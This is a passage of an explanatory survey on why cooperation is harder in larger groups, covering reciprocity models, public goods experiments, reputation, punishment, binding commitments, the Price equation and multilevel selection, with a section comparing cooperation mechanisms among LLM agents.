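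Reciprocators need more assortment to spread in larger groups. Suppose a game lasts 100 rounds on average, and each of a reciprocator's groupmates is also a reciprocator with probability ρ, independently of the others. In the two-player game with 10 and 30 cents, tit-for-tat spreads once ρ is above 0.005. In the public goods game with r = 2 and the strictest threshold, ρ has to be above 0.14 for 4 players and 0.49 for 64. The figure for 64 players would be the same if they played only once. In Boyd and Richerson's model, selection is unlikely to favour cooperation in groups of more than about ten unless the members are closely related.

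Boyd later found that cooperation could evolve under more conditions. Schonmann and Boyd (2016), in *A simple rule for the evolution of contingent cooperation in large groups*, argue that earlier models wrongly treated groupmates as independent draws. If two members of a group share a gene by common descent, the others are more likely to share it too. Reciprocators therefore cluster, so some groups have many even when the average group has few.

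In Schonmann and Boyd's model of large groups, a rare reciprocator finds itself in a group where at least a fraction θ are reciprocators with probability

(1 − θ)^(1/R − 1)

where R is the relatedness within groups. If R is 0.05 and θ is 0.2, this comes to 1.4%. With independent draws in a group of 64, it would be about 0.006%. A 1.4% chance can be enough if cooperation, once established, pays off for many rounds.

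This argument works only with a low threshold, which makes sense only if cooperation is very productive. When a fifth of the group contributes, contributors break even only if r is at least 5. With r = 2, at least half the group has to contribute, and the probability falls to about two in a million. Cooperation can decline even when r is high. Schonmann and Boyd simulated a repeated public goods game with groups of about 80, a threshold of 20% and the equivalent of r = 16. Cooperators fell from 10% of the population to 7% over 1,100 generations because free riders in the cooperating groups did better than the contributors beside them.

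In *Revisiting "The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups"*, Takezawa and Price (2010) replied to the 1988 model by letting cooperation vary continuously, so that reciprocators can respond to a small drop in cooperation with a small drop of their own. In *When is bigger better?*, however, Powers and Lehmann (2016) argue that many of the mechanisms theorists propose to explain large-scale cooperation would quickly become ineffective as groups grew.

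### Are people less willing to reciprocate in larger groups?

Reciprocity could also weaken because people care less about matching a crowd's behaviour than one partner's. Li and Noussair tested this with 66 students in groups of 2, 4 and 8, holding the marginal per-capita return at 0.7. Each student had 20 points and stated in a table how many they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others. They learned the others' choices only at the end.

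The share of conditional cooperators hardly changed with group size, at 45% in pairs and 48% in both larger groups. Two thirds of the students kept the same type of strategy at all three sizes. For each extra point that others gave on average, students who were conditional cooperators in every group size added 0.76 points in pairs, 0.78 in groups of 4 and 0.80 in groups of 8. When students had to decide without knowing what others would give, they contributed 4.9 points in pairs, 6.8 in groups of 4 and 7.2 in groups of 8. Li and Noussair infer that students correctly expected a single partner to give less than the average member of a larger group.

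So people remain willing to reciprocate in groups of up to at least 8 players, but they do so imperfectly at every size. If everyone gave 78% of what the others gave in the previous round, contributions would shrink to about a tenth of their starting level in nine rounds. Li and Noussair caution that the result might not hold if the return fell as the group grew. In their experiment, r rose from 1.4 to 5.6, which made cooperation far more valuable in the groups of 8.

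Between 14% and 20% of the students were "hump-shaped" contributors, who give more as others give more, up to a point, and then give less. *Partial exploiters sustain cooperation* (2026) simulates the evolution of such players alongside conditional cooperators, unconditional cooperators and free riders, in groups of 3 to 16. Which strategy becomes most common depends on group size and on how steeply the benefit rises with contributions. In one setting, conditional cooperators are the most common in groups of 4.

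### Experiments that hold the required patience constant

Larger groups may cooperate less in a repeated game because cooperation requires a higher w, or because players doubt each other more. *Cooperation in multiplayer dilemmas* (Martínez-Martínez and Normann, 2025) separates these explanations by using a game in which the required w is the same for groups of 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9. In the basic version, each player earns 14 if all cooperate and 10 if nobody does. A lone defector earns 18 and a lone cooperator earns 6, regardless of group size. With these payoffs, grim trigger is an equilibrium if w is above 0.5.

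The researchers recruited 142 students in Düsseldorf. Each played 21 games, which ended at random and lasted a minute on average. Players could change their action at any moment, and they saw what proportion of their group was cooperating but not who had defected. About half the students could only cooperate or defect. The share of time they cooperated fell steadily with group size, from 57.2% in pairs to 13.2% in groups of 9.

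The gap between small and large groups widened with experience. From the first seven games to the last seven, cooperation rose by 29 percentage points in pairs and 45 points in groups of 3, while larger groups didn't learn to cooperate. Groups of 4 or more lost almost all their cooperation within the first minute and rarely, if ever, got everyone to cooperate at once.

Martínez-Martínez and Normann attribute this to strategic uncertainty, meaning doubt about which strategy the others will choose. Suppose a player thinks each of the others is equally likely to use grim trigger or to defect from the start. Grim trigger is then the better bet only if w is at least 0.67 in a pair or 0.996 in a group of 9. Measured from one tenth of a second to the next, w was 0.998, which would make grim trigger the better bet at every group size. But people can't react in a tenth of a second. If they take a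 full second, w is about 0.98, too low for grim trigger to be the better bet in a group of 9.

The decline did not appear under all payoffs. When a lone defector earned 22 instead of 18, cooperation was lower overall and group size had no statistically significant effect, probably because cooperation had less room to fall. The other half of the students could choose any level of cooperation with a slider. They cooperated much less than the students who had only two options, even though the slider would have let them build trust in small steps.

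Weimann and colleagues found that larger groups contributed more when the return stayed the same, but full cooperation also became more valuable as their groups grew. Here it was worth 14 to each player at every group size, which may explain why the results seem to conflict.

### Doubt about the others

In *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues (2024) tested the same explanation by balancing group size against the temptation to defect. In their game, each player earns $20 in a round if everyone cooperates and $11 if nobody does. A single defector denies everyone else the benefit. Cooperating costs $9 in one version and $1 in the other, and after each round there is a 3/4 chance of another.

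A player who tries to cooperate in the $9 version gives up $9 in the first round. If all the others are also using grim trigger, the player gains an extra $9 in each later round, of which there are three on average. Trying is therefore worthwhile if the chance that all the others cooperate is at least 1/3. The required probability that each other player cooperates is 0.33 with one other player and 0.69 with three, because 0.69³ is about 1/3. In the $1 version, the required probability is 0.33 in groups of 4 and 0.69 in groups of 10.

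The 252 students in the main experiment each played 20 games. The table shows how they behaved in the last five.

| | 2 players, $9 | 4 players, $9 | 4 players, $1 | 10 players, $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required trust in each other player | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Cooperation in the first round | 50.3% | 3.5% | 79.2% | 35.7% |
| Cooperation in later rounds | 45.0% | 0.6% | 40.9% | 18.5% |

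Increasing the group size from 2 to 4 players at the same cost nearly eliminated cooperation. Pairs in the $9 version and groups of 4 in the $1 version, which require the same trust, cooperated at similar rates in later rounds. Their first-round choices were less similar, with 79% of the players in the groups of 4 trying to cooperate, compared with 50% of the players in pairs. In the groups of 10, more than a third of the players were still trying to cooperate in the last five games, but no player ever had all nine groupmates cooperate in the first round.

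Groups of four succeeded less often than pairs even when only two of the four had to cooperate. Boczoń and colleagues tested this in a $9 version of the game because getting everyone to cooperate is mechanically harder with four people than with two. The groups succeeded in 25.5% of rounds, compared with 36.0% for pairs, though they did better than groups in which all four had to cooperate. When any two cooperators are enough, each of the four players would rather leave the cooperating to someone else.

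The same people also changed how much they cooperated when their group changed size. After ten games in groups of 4, 18% were cooperating in the first round. When the researchers then put them in pairs, the figure rose immediately to 60%. Players who went from pairs to groups of 4 kept cooperating at first, but by the tenth game in the larger group, cooperation had fallen to 17%.

Letting players talk made the largest difference. In groups of 4 with the $9 cost, a free-form chat before each game raised first-round cooperation from almost zero to 98.8%, and cooperation in later rounds reached 80.6%. Chat could not make up for the weak incentive to cooperate when the researchers lowered the chance of another round to 1/2, where grim trigger is only just an equilibrium. After chatting, 30% of players cooperated in the first round and 4.4% in later rounds.

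## Reputation, punishment and rules in larger groups

Four people can talk before each game, but most members of a large population meet as strangers. Reputation lets people reward or avoid someone they have never met. Punishment imposes a direct loss on free riders, and rules set before the game starts can bind people to contribute. All three become harder to use as the group grows, though not always for the same reason.

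### Helping people who help others

In indirect reciprocity, a player who helps someone is later helped by third parties who know about it, rather than by the person they helped, as in tit-for-tat. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund modelled this in *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring* (1998). Members of a population meet in random pairs, and one member of each pair, the donor, can give up c units of payoff to give the other a benefit b. Helping raises the donor's "image score" and refusing lowers it.

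Suppose helping costs 10 cents and gives the recipient 30. Everyone helps unless they know that the recipient is a free rider. A person who follows this rule pays 10 cents as a donor and gets 30 as a recipient, so they gain 20 cents over the two turns. A free rider pays nothing and still gets 30 cents from any donor who doesn't know their record. If donors know a recipient's record with probability q, helping pays better than free riding when

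b − c > (1 − q) × b

which simplifies to q > c/b. In this example, q has to be above 1/3.

Population size usually affects q, although it does not appear in the condition. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) notes that people are less likely to know a new partner's reputation in a larger population or a sparser social network. If everyone can keep track of 150 others, q is above 1/3 in a population of up to 450. In a town of 10,000, q is 1.5% and people gain more by free riding than by cooperating. Gossip and online ratings can keep q high in much larger populations. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) describes experiments in which people acted on third-party reports even when the reports were unreliable.

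Image scoring has another weakness, even when everyone knows everyone's record. A donor who refuses to help a free rider loses image score, just as a selfish donor would. People who help everybody avoid this loss. When there are no free riders, they do as well as donors who would refuse free riders, so they can become common by chance, and free riders can then spread. Game theorists call these unconditional helpers second-order free riders, because they benefit when others refuse to help free riders but never refuse themselves.

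More elaborate norms solve this by treating some refusals as justified. A donor with a good reputation keeps it after refusing to help someone with a bad one. Theorists have identified eight such norms, known as the "leading eight", that can keep cooperation stable. But to judge a donor under these norms, observers need to know the recipient's reputation as well as what the donor did.

People also need to agree about each other's reputations. Suppose Ann thinks Carl is a free rider and refuses to help him, while Ben thinks well of Carl. Ben concludes that Ann is selfish and later refuses to help her, which looks unjustified to everyone who likes Ann. A single mistake about Carl can spread into disagreements about people who have never met him. *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) found that most of the leading eight strategies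 stop being stable when people form their own opinions and sometimes misperceive what happened.

Disagreement about reputations is hard to avoid in a large population. If each observer independently misjudges an act 5% of the time, the probability that all observers judge it correctly is 0.36 for 20 observers and 0.006 for 100. A public record helps because it gives everyone the same opinion, even when the record is wrong.

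### Groups with good and bad members

A player in a larger group may face people with good and bad reputations at the same time, and a contribution benefits them all. Suzuki and Akiyama simulated this in *Reputation and the evolution of cooperation in sizable groups* (2005). Cooperation based on reputation could evolve in groups of four, but this became harder as groups grew.

In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for norms that could work in such groups. In their public goods game, each player has a good or bad reputation and everyone applies the same norm. With three players, r = 2 and error rates of 2%, they found 656 combinations of a norm and a cooperative strategy that no other strategy could invade. When they lowered r to 1.1, this was true of only 128 of them. All 128 follow a rule they call "all good, help; one bad, halt".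 A player contributes if both of the others have good reputations, but a player with a good reputation keeps their unit if one of the others has a bad one. The same rule did best with four players.

The rule is strict enough to stop free riders from spreading, but it is likely to reduce cooperation in large groups. If 5% of a population has a bad reputation at any time, a player in a random group of 4 has only good partners 86% of the time. In a group of 64, this happens only 4% of the time, so players following the rule would rarely contribute. Random mistakes cause a similar problem for grim trigger.

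Groups can also get stuck with bad reputations. Wei and colleagues found that in 12 of the 128 combinations, once too many players have bad reputations, they have little chance to earn good ones, and the population settles into defection. In the corresponding two-player models, a population recovers from any starting point.

### Punishing free riders one at a time

A contributor who responds to a free rider by keeping their own unit mostly hurts other contributors, whereas a fine hurts only the free rider. In many experiments, players can pay 1 to take 3 from a person they choose. In the public goods game with r = 2 and 64 players, a free rider saves 0.97 a round, so at that rate another player can cancel the gain by paying about 0.32.

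But the punisher pays for something that benefits the whole group. If the fine persuades the free rider to contribute, each of the others gains only 0.03 a round, and the punisher needs more than 10 rounds to recover the cost. In a group of 4, the fine costs about 0.17 and the punisher gains 0.5 in the next round. As groups grow, each member's share of the benefit shrinks, which discourages punishing as well as contributing.

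Members who contribute but leave the punishing to others are second-order free riders, because they benefit from punishment without the burden of carrying it out. If people copy whoever does better, punishers become rarer until free riding is advantageous again. Punishing people who fail to punish has the same problem, because someone must take on that burden too. When nearly everyone contributes, punishers rarely have to act, so their disadvantage is small. This is one reason some theorists think cultural group selection could preserve them.

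Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles proposed another solution in *Coordinated punishment of defectors sustains cooperation and can proliferate when rare* (2010). In their model, individuals first signal that they are willing to punish, then punish only if enough others signal too. The punishers' total loss from punishing a free rider also falls as more of them join in, as it might when a crowd confronts one person. A punisher who finds too few allies loses only the small amount it takes to signal. As a result, punishment can spread even when punishers are rare at first, and it raises the group's average payoff.

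If the other 63 members of the group of 64 split the 0.32 cost of punishment equally, each would pay about 0.005 and recover it as soon as the free rider contributed once. Some members might still hope that others will punish the free rider. When the group has just enough punishers, each has a reason to stay because punishment stops if one leaves, but that reason disappears when there are punishers to spare.

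### Turkana warriors

The best-known field evidence for punishment in large groups comes from the Turkana, nomadic herders in East Africa who have no central political authority. Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd studied 88 of their raids on other groups for *Punishment sustains large-scale cooperation in prestate warfare* (2011). Raiding parties had several hundred warriors, most of whom were not related and did not see each other every day. Warriors risked their lives, and some deserted or held back from the fighting. Their communities punished this with collective beatings and fines.

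Mathew and Boyd concluded that punishment helps sustain cooperation among people who barely know each other. They also argued that Turkana norms of warfare benefit the whole population of about half a million at the expense of smaller groups within it.

Nicolas Baumard and Pierre Liénard disputed this reading in a letter, *Second- or third-party punishment?* (2011). They argued that punishment that looks public-spirited can be self-interested. A deserter puts the other warriors in danger, so they have a personal reason to punish desertion. If Baumard and Liénard are right, the raids are weak evidence that people punish on behalf of others even when they lose out overall by doing so. The raids would still be evidence that a society can organise punishment for groups of several hundred, and Boyd, Gintis and Bowles's model doesn't require that punishers lose out overall.

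The study cannot show how much cooperation depends on punishment, because it includes no comparable raids without sanctions. It also did not test whether punishment becomes less effective as raiding parties grow.

### Reputation and punishment with 4, 20 and 40 players

Wu and colleagues tested both remedies in groups of different sizes. Their first study, with 820 Americans, included neither remedy. With r fixed at 1.6, only the groups of 20 contributed significantly less than the groups of 4. People in the groups of 20 expected less cooperation from others and were less confident that their group could succeed, which statistically accounted for part of the drop. When the researchers instead fixed the marginal per-capita return at 0.4, group size had no significant effect.

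In the second study, 1,132 people chose between contributing all 20 tokens and keeping them, with r again at 1.6. One third of the conditions offered neither reputation nor punishment. In the reputation conditions, some or all of the other group members would see each person's choice and then pick a partner for another task in which that partner could earn more. In the punishment conditions, each player could pay up to 10 tokens to take three times as much from others. Both remedies raised cooperation. The table, calculated from the study's regression, shows how many times higher the odds of contributing were than in anonymous groups of the same size.

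| | 4 players | 20 players | 40 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation | 2.9 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Punishment | 2.8 | 1.4 | 1.3 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that both remedies work regardless of group size, because the differences between sizes were not statistically significant. The data on punishment don't support so strong a conclusion. Punishment's estimated effect was much smaller in the larger groups, and the difference between groups of 4 and 40 was fairly close to significant (p = 0.08). The study may have been too small to detect a real decline.

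The design also favoured punishment in large groups. In a group of 4, a free rider saved 12 tokens, but the other three could together take away up to 90. In a group of 40, a free rider saved 19.2 tokens, but the others could together take away up to 1,170. Few real groups of 40 can monitor everyone so easily. People played only once, so the study measured how they responded to the threat of punishment, not whether they would keep paying to punish others.

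The experiment and Suzuki and Akiyama's simulations tested different uses of reputation, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. In the simulations, players withheld cooperation from groups with bad members, which could damage the players' own reputations and lead others to defect in turn. In the experiment, people competed to be chosen for a task with one partner. Turning down a free rider harmed no one else, and competition for partners may be stronger in a larger group.

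### Agreeing to be bound by a rule

A group can avoid the problem of repeated punishment by adopting a binding rule in advance, but its members first have to agree on one. Detemple and Kosfeld (2025) tested how group size affects this agreement in *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation*. They had 308 students play 20 rounds in fixed groups of 4, 8 or 12, with r at 2.4 and 10 points for each player in each round.

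Players first said whether they were willing to commit all their points. The commitment became binding only if every volunteer then voted for it. Each volunteer paid 1 point to set it up. Players who had not volunteered could keep their points and still share in the benefits.

| | 4 players | 8 players | 12 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which a commitment became binding | 39% | 15% | 11% |
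| Rounds with any volunteers in which everyone volunteered | 37% | 12% | 2% |
| Votes that passed when at least 75%, but not all, volunteered | 44% | 11% | 13% |
| Average contribution (out of 10) | 6.0 | 3.2 | 2.4 |

Institutions formed in only one round in seven or nine in the larger groups. That is a steep fall, though Detemple and Kosfeld go further and write that institutions almost never form there. With r fixed, a commitment that covers a given share of the group is equally profitable for its members at every group size, so the usual explanation, that each member gains less in a larger group, doesn't fit well here.

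The unanimity rule explains much of the fall. About a fifth of the students always voted against a commitment that covered most but not all of the group. This share did not differ significantly between group sizes, but a larger group is more likely to include at least one such student. In the experiment, 42% of groups with 4 players did, compared with 77% of those with 8 and 90% of those with 12.

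These students rejected a commitment that would have earned them more than the 10 points each player gets if nobody contributes. If 11 of 12 players commit and the last contributes nothing, each of the 11 earns 21 points and the outsider earns 32. The students who voted no almost always voted yes when everybody had volunteered, so they probably objected to the outsider's advantage rather than to commitments in general.

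Larger groups also had more trouble getting everyone to volunteer. When a vote failed because some players had stayed out, those players volunteered in the next round 45% of the time in groups of 4, compared with 28% in the larger groups. This may be partly because staying out earns more in a larger group. If all the others are bound to contribute, a player who stays out earns an extra 5 points in a group of 4 and 9 in a group of 12.

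Majority voting would prevent one person from blocking everyone else, but it works only if someone can enforce the decision on those who lose the vote. Detemple and Kosfeld contrast the European Emissions Trading System, which uses majority voting backed by existing institutions, with the Paris Agreement on climate change, which relies on voluntary targets without formal enforcement.

### Splitting a large problem into smaller ones

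Outside the laboratory, many communities of far more than 12 people manage shared resources. Detemple and Kosfeld cite a field study in which groups of 60 to 80 households were the most successful at organising collective action. Ostrom offered one explanation in *Governing the Commons* (1990), which compared institutions that had managed common-pool resources successfully with others that had failed or were fragile. When a resource was part of a larger system, the successful institutions organised its use, monitoring and enforcement in several layers, which Ostrom called "nested enterprises".

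One of Ostrom's examples is a federation of nine irrigation associations in the Philippines that share a dam in need of frequent repairs. The federation divides the labour and materials among the associations, and each association organises its own members. A farmer therefore deals mostly with neighbours, and the federation deals with nine associations instead of every farmer.

Layers reduce the number of parties who have to agree, but splitting a group is not enough. Suppose Detemple and Kosfeld's group of 12 were divided into three teams of 4, and all 12 people still shared the benefits. If one team committed alone, each of its members would earn 7 points, less than the 10 they would earn if nobody contributed. If representatives of all three teams agreed that every team would contribute, everybody would earn 23. The upper layer has to link the teams' commitments, and each team has to make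 sure its own members comply. If a team's work mainly benefited that team, it would need the upper layer less.

Ostrom's evidence shows that nested institutions can last a long time, but it doesn't establish how much of their success comes from nesting. As with village sizes, nobody assigned these institutions at random, and communities with more trust may have found it easier to build several layers.

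### Which mechanisms work for AI agents?

AI agents can use many of the same remedies. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four of them with LLM agents, which are large language models that choose actions in an environment. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points and matched it with every combination of the others in four social dilemmas.

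The four remedies work as follows:

- **Repetition:** The same players meet again and remember recent rounds.
- **Reputation:** Players meet new partners each round and see their recent records. In a richer version, they also see the records of those partners' earlier partners.
- **Mediation:** Players can let a third party choose for them. For example, the mediator might contribute for everyone if all players delegate to it and keep everyone's units if any player does not.
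- **Contracts:** Players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does. If keeping a unit saves 0.5, a contract that makes anyone who keeps it pay the others 0.6 removes the temptation.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that each of these can, under suitable conditions, make cooperation an equilibrium among selfish players. In practice, the results were very different. The table scales payoffs so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last two columns are rescaled from the payoffs they report for each game.

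| | All four games | Prisoner's dilemma, 2 players | Public goods game, 3 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.33 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Reputation, longer chain of records | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

Everything except contracts worked much less well in the three-player game than in the two-player one. This is consistent with reciprocity being hard to direct at one member of a group, but the payoffs also differ between the games, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of group size.

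Reputation did worst, and giving agents more information made it less effective. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that a contract makes explicit how it changes the incentives, while an agent has to guess what a partner's history means. The agents also had no way to agree on a norm for judging each other. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record yet. Tewolde cautions that other versions of these mechanisms might rank differently.

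The researchers simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common. The scores for repetition, mediation and contracts all rose to at least 0.99, while the score without any mechanism fell to 0.02. The researchers could not run this test for reputation.

### What earlier AI experiments found

Vallinder and Hughes had obtained more encouraging results for reputation with older models. They had 12 agents play a donor game in which the recipient received twice what the donor gave up. Agents never met the same partner again, but they could see what the recipient had recently given and how that recipient's own partner had behaved before. After each game, the six richest agents survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. They ran this process for ten generations.

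Average earnings rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but not reliably with Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o. Even Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded in only three of five runs. In those three, agents in the first generation gave away an average of at least 50% of their resources, compared with 44% and 47% in the two failed runs. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation has to start above some threshold, although five runs are too few to locate one.

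The option to punish helped some models and hurt others. Agents could give up some of their own resources to remove twice that amount from a recipient. Claude 3.5 Sonnet punished in only 0.06% of encounters and ended up richer on average, while Gemini 1.5 Flash punished in 14% and ended up much poorer.

The contrast with CoopEval may arise partly because Vallinder and Hughes built each population from a single model, whereas Tewolde and colleagues mixed models, so agents could not count on their partners to reason as they did. How agents share information may also matter. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) studies self-interested LLM agents that gossip in ordinary language. According to *The Reciprocity Gradient*, such gossip can sustain cooperation if agents read each other's messages before acting. Wei and colleagues found that language models with more social information were more inclined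 to punish by defecting, but did not fully follow the "all good, help; one bad, halt" rule.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents would give up some of their own payoff to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of the same model played 15 rounds of a public goods game with a multiplier (r) of 1.6. In each round, every agent chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that did not.

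Models trained to reason at length before answering generally contributed less than other models. Out of 20 tokens, o1-mini contributed 5.4 on average, o1-preview 9.2 and the versions of o3-mini between 9.3 and 12.6. Among the others, GPT-4o contributed 13.7, DeepSeek-V3 14.3 and Llama-3.3-70B 18.7, slightly more than the 18.3 in a similar experiment with people. The people punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the opposite. The results for o1-preview and the strongest setting of o3-mini come from one run each.

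Later results make it doubtful that reasoning itself was the cause. In CoopEval, newer models defected almost every time without a mechanism, whether they used reasoning or not. GPT-4o, which never counted as a free rider in the seven-agent game, free-rode about 80% of the time in CoopEval's public goods game. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately gave their agents no goal, whereas Tewolde and colleagues told theirs to maximise their own points and had them play only once. The instructions and the rules of the game may therefore affect cooperation as much as the type of model does.

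Wu and colleagues deliberately varied group size, as did Detemple and Kosfeld, but none of these AI experiments did. Vallinder and Hughes always used 12 agents playing in pairs, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues always used seven agents, and CoopEval's games have two or three players. This matters most for contracts, the mechanism that did best. In CoopEval's formal analysis, a contract takes effect once every player accepts it. Two or three agents usually all accepted, but groups of 8 and 12 people usually failed to reach the unanimous agreement they needed.

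## How selection within and between groups shapes cooperation

Contracts, fines and reputations can make cooperation benefit the individual. Cooperation can also spread without benefiting the individual if cooperative groups grow faster than others. Cooperators may then become more common in the whole population even though free riders outdo them within every group. The same arithmetic applies to genes, customs and AI agents that developers copy based on their payoffs. Cooperation can spread this way only if groups differ in how cooperative they are, and large groups often differ very little.

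### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price published an equation that separates what happens inside groups from what happens between them. For groups that start out equal in size, it is

w̄ Δp = Cov(wᵢ, pᵢ) + E(wᵢ Δpᵢ)

- pᵢ is the share of cooperators in group i, and Δpᵢ is the change in that share over one generation
- wᵢ is the growth of group i, measured as offspring per member, and w̄ is the average of wᵢ over all groups
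- Δp is the change in the share of cooperators in the whole population
- E means the average over all groups
- Cov(wᵢ, pᵢ) is the covariance of growth and cooperation, which is positive if groups with more cooperators grow faster

The covariance is the between-group part of the change, and the last term is the within-group part.

Suppose two groups of 10 play the public goods game once with r = 2. Each player's payoff is their average number of offspring, and offspring inherit their parent's strategy.

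| | First group | Second group | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators before | 9 of 10 (90%) | 1 of 10 (10%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Offspring per cooperator | 1.8 | 0.2 | |
| Offspring per free rider | 2.8 | 1.2 | |
| All offspring | 19 | 11 | 30 |
| Offspring who cooperate | 16.2 (85%) | 0.2 (2%) | 16.4 (55%) |

Each free rider has one more offspring than a cooperator in the same group, so the share of cooperators falls in both groups. But the first group produces 19 of the 30 offspring, and most of those are cooperators, so the overall share rises from 50% to 55%. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

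In the Price equation, the groups' growth rates are 1.9 and 1.1, which average 1.5. The between-group part is +0.16 and the within-group part is −0.09. Dividing their sum, 0.07, by the average growth rate of 1.5 gives a rise of about 0.047, or 4.7 percentage points, in the share of cooperators.

The gain is temporary if the groups stay apart. With the same rules, the overall share of cooperators reaches 60% after two generations but falls to 38% after five, because free riders take over the first group. Cooperators keep gaining only if the population keeps forming new groups that differ from each other.

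The equation also only records change, without identifying its causes. If the first group had grown faster because it had better land, the covariance would still be positive, even though cooperation had not caused the faster growth.

### Why large random groups look alike

For the public goods game, the two parts of the Price equation combine into a short rule. Let p̄ be the overall share of cooperators, and let F be the variance of pᵢ between groups divided by p̄(1 − p̄). F is 0 if every group has the same mix and 1 if each group contains only cooperators or only free riders. Cooperators become more common if

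F > 1/r

In the example, F is 0.16/0.25, or 0.64, which is above the 0.5 that r = 2 requires.

If individuals join groups at random, the variance between groups is p̄(1 − p̄)/n, so F is 1/n, or 0.25 for groups of 4 and 0.016 for groups of 64. Cooperators then gain only if r is greater than n, in which case even a selfish individual would contribute.

Groups as cooperative as the first one in the example also become extremely rare as groups get larger. If half of a population cooperates, at least 90% of members will be cooperators in about 1 in 93 random groups of 10, but in only about 1 in 200 billion random groups of 64.

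Groups of relatives stay different from each other even when the groups are large. If R is the relatedness within groups, F is R + (1 − R)/n, which never falls below R. With r = 2, R has to be above 0.33 in groups of 4 and 0.49 in groups of 64. Full siblings, with a relatedness of 0.5, would just qualify in groups of 64, but first cousins, at 0.125, would not qualify even in groups of 4.

### Many groups or few neighbours

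In *Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection* (2006), Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak describe a way for cooperation to evolve without placing relatives together at the start. In their model, individuals interact only with members of their own group, and those who earn more reproduce faster. Offspring stay in their parent's group. When a group outgrows its maximum size n, a randomly chosen member usually dies. Occasionally the group splits in two instead, and another randomly chosen group dies out. Cooperative groups reach the maximum sooner and therefore split more often.

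Let b be the benefit that a cooperator provides to others, c the cost to the cooperator and m the number of groups. Selection favours cooperation if

b/c > 1 + n/m

Here "favours" means that a single cooperator is more likely to take over the population than it would be if both strategies had equal payoffs. If a population of 10,000 is split into 1,000 groups of 10, the benefit has to be only 1.01 times the cost. With 100 groups of 100, it has to be twice the cost, and with 25 groups of 400, 17 times. In the public goods game with r = 2 and 64 players, a contributor loses 0.97 and the others gain 1.97 in total. Selection would therefore favour cooperation only if there were more than about 60 groups of that size.

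The condition assumes that the game has only a small effect on reproduction, that groups rarely split, that n and m are large, and that nobody changes groups. Migration raises the required ratio because it makes groups more alike and lets free riders join groups of cooperators.

Cooperators can also stay together in a population with no separate groups, if everyone interacts only with a few neighbours. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, studied networks in which each individual has k neighbours. A cooperator pays c for each neighbour and gives each of them b. From time to time a random individual dies, and its neighbours compete to fill the empty place, with better odds for those who earn more. Selection favours cooperation if

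b/c > k

When a cooperator and a free rider compete for the same empty place, the cooperator has on average one more cooperating neighbour, because offspring settle next to their parents. That neighbour gives it an extra benefit b, but the cooperator loses c for each of the k neighbours it helps. The cooperator therefore has the advantage if b is greater than ck.

This condition does not depend on population size. On a grid where everyone has four neighbours, the benefit has to be more than four times the cost, whether the grid holds ten thousand individuals or a million. Having more neighbours makes cooperation harder. Someone who helps 150 acquaintances equally would need a benefit-to-cost ratio above 150.

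Like Traulsen and Nowak's condition, the rule assumes that the game has a small effect on reproduction. It also assumes the population is much larger than k. In simulations with 100 and 500 individuals, Ohtsuki and colleagues found that a benefit-to-cost ratio above k was necessary but not always enough, and that the rule fitted better in the larger population. It fitted somewhat less well on networks where a few individuals have very many neighbours.

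How strategies spread matters even more. If individuals either keep their own strategy or copy a neighbour's, depending on who earns more, the threshold rises to k + 2. If successful individuals reproduce first and their offspring then replace a random neighbour, selection never favours cooperation, because a cooperator at the edge of a cluster competes directly with the neighbouring free rider it helps. Applying the rule to people or software therefore requires knowing how they choose whom to copy.

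Real contacts also differ in strength. In *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019) replace the number of neighbours, k, with an "effective degree" that accounts for the strength of each tie. A person with hundreds of acquaintances but only a few close ties could have a low effective degree, which would make cooperation easier to sustain than the number of acquaintances suggests.

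### Hens chosen by the cage

Hens in shared cages sometimes peck each other to death, so a breeder who keeps the best layer from each cage may end up breeding from aggressive hens. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes an experiment, begun in 1982 with White Leghorn hens, in which Muir selected whole cages instead. Muir housed hens with the same father together, then kept or rejected each family as a group. The cages held nine birds, according to *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, a review of such experiments.

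Annual mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, with most of the improvement coming by the third. The number of eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237, mostly because hens lived longer. Their average survival doubled, from 169 to 348 days of the year, while their daily laying rate rose by about a third, from 52% to 68%.

Muir also kept a line of unselected hens in individual cages. Their mortality was 9.1%, so by the sixth generation the selected hens in shared cages were dying no more often than unselected hens housed alone. Muir suggests that breeding hens this way may remove the need to trim their beaks, which farmers do to limit injuries from pecking.

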